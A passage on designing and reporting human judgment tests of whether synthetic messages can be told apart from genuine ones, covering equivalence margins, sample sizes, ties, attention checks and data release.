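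To support a claim of indistinguishability, the evaluator needs an equivalence test. The test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is large enough to matter, and the evaluator checks whether the data reject it. The evaluator has to decide how large a difference matters before seeing the data. For pairs, the margin might be five percentage points on either side of 50%, which corresponds to a d′ of about ±0.18. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out an accuracy of 55% or more and the other to rule out 45% or less. Both succeed if the 90% confidence interval for accuracy lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

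The company's study is too small for this. With 160 independent pairs, the interval extends 6.5 points to each side, so even a score of exactly 50% would fail. If the messages are indistinguishable, the evaluator needs about 860 independent pairs for an 80% chance of passing, which means reading more than 1,700 messages, over five times the budget. Arrays of four with the same margin in d′ would require about 3,100 messages. A margin of ten points would require only about 210 pairs, but it would allow judges to be right 59% of the time.

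Two results near chance from Wang and colleagues show why the interval matters. On Reddit, judges mistook the best model's replies for the real user's 50% of the time, with a 95% interval of ±5.1 points. The 90% interval is about 46% to 54%, which is within the five-point margin. In the chatbot setting, a simpler model scored 49% ± 6.1. Its 90% interval extends down to about 44%, which is outside the margin. Wang and colleagues did not set a margin, so applying one here is only an illustration.

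A result can also show both a significant difference and equivalence if judges can tell the messages apart, but only barely. For example, if judges got 52% of 4,000 independent pairs right, that would be significantly above chance, but the 90% interval of 50.7% to 53.3% would still be well inside the margin.

A finding of equivalence applies only to the kind of judge in the study. In Li and colleagues' experiment, standard numerical tests reported a problem almost twice as often as people who looked for signs of a faulty statistical model in plots. A program might also separate synthetic messages from real ones that people can't tell apart. Judges can also score near chance because the task is too hard or they aren't trying. Wang and colleagues' judges took about 48% longer per word on Reddit than in the chatbot setting, and the researchers advise particular caution about the Reddit results.

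A few deliberately obvious items will identify careless judges, but the evaluator must not use the real trials to decide whom to keep. Cook describes an experiment in which two of ten plot arrays were easy checks, and people who failed a check could stay in the study if they got at least two of the other arrays right. That rule could make pure guessing look like skill in an authenticity test. With eight arrays of four items each, guessers who get at least two right average 34% correct, compared with 25% for all guessers.

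### Ties, confidence and fresh fillers

Judges who see no difference can say so if the evaluator allows ties. Xu and colleagues let participants answer "left", "right" or "tie", and counted each tie as half a win for each source. In 102 comparisons between the generators DiT and StyleGAN-XL, people preferred DiT 42 times and StyleGAN-XL 16 times, with 44 ties. DiT's win rate is 63% if ties count as half wins and 72% if they are left out. Under the equal-variance model, people who had to choose would have preferred DiT about 65% of the time, so leaving out ties exaggerates the difference and counting them as half wins slightly understates it.

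The number of ties adds information that the win rate leaves out. The win rate is 50% whether every judge answers "tie" or half strongly prefer one side and half the other. Xu and colleagues also describe a consistent preference for the generator SiT-SDE over SoFlow, based on 27 wins, 18 losses and 38 ties. If the judges had no overall preference, a split between wins and losses at least that uneven would still occur about 23% of the time, so the evidence for that preference is weak.

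They included two sets of real photographs to check the judges, who should have had no preference between them. An evaluator can likewise compare two random halves of the genuine customer messages as a baseline.

Confidence ratings take the judge a few seconds and let the evaluator plot an ROC curve. Long and Kay could not plot one because Reda and Szafir had not collected confidence ratings. Cook's experiments also asked people why they had chosen a plot. Asking for reasons can reveal that judges relied on length or some other irrelevant cue.

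The evaluator should put the synthetic message in each of the four positions 20 times and draw new genuine messages for every trial. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read* (2014) points out that a lineup compares the real plot with only a small sample of the possible null plots. If every judge saw the same three genuine messages, the result would mostly reflect those three. Xu and colleagues drew a new random sequence for each participant, so their 4,800 pairs contained 9,509 different pictures out of a possible 9,600. Few verdicts shared a picture, and the researchers' confidence intervals were similar whether they resampled trials or participants.

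### What to publish

Long and Kay could re-analyse Reda and Szafir's experiment only because the data were public. The most useful record has one row per trial, with the judge, every item shown, its position, the answer, the confidence rating and the response time. Xu and colleagues promise to release their pictures and judgments, and they list the random seed for each session, which helps others reconstruct the sequences. Real customers' messages may be too private to publish, but others can still check the statistics if the evaluator replaces the messages with code numbers.

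| What to report | Single items | Pairs | Arrays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | Hit rate and false-alarm rate | Accuracy for each order | Accuracy for each position, or average rank |
| Chance rate | 50% with equal numbers | 50% | 1/m |
| Sensitivity | d′ and criterion | d′ | d′ and the number of items |
| Other answers | Confidence ratings | Ties and how they were scored | "None" answers, and which fillers judges chose |
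| Genuine items | Their share of all items | How they were matched | How they were matched and how often they were redrawn |
| Checks | Pass rate of genuine items | Genuine-against-genuine win rate | Mock-witness test, simple rules and target-absent arrays |
| Sample | Judges, different items, and verdicts per judge and per item | The same | The same, plus the number of different arrays |
| Claim of no difference | Margin and 90% interval for d′ | The same, or for accuracy | The same, or for accuracy |
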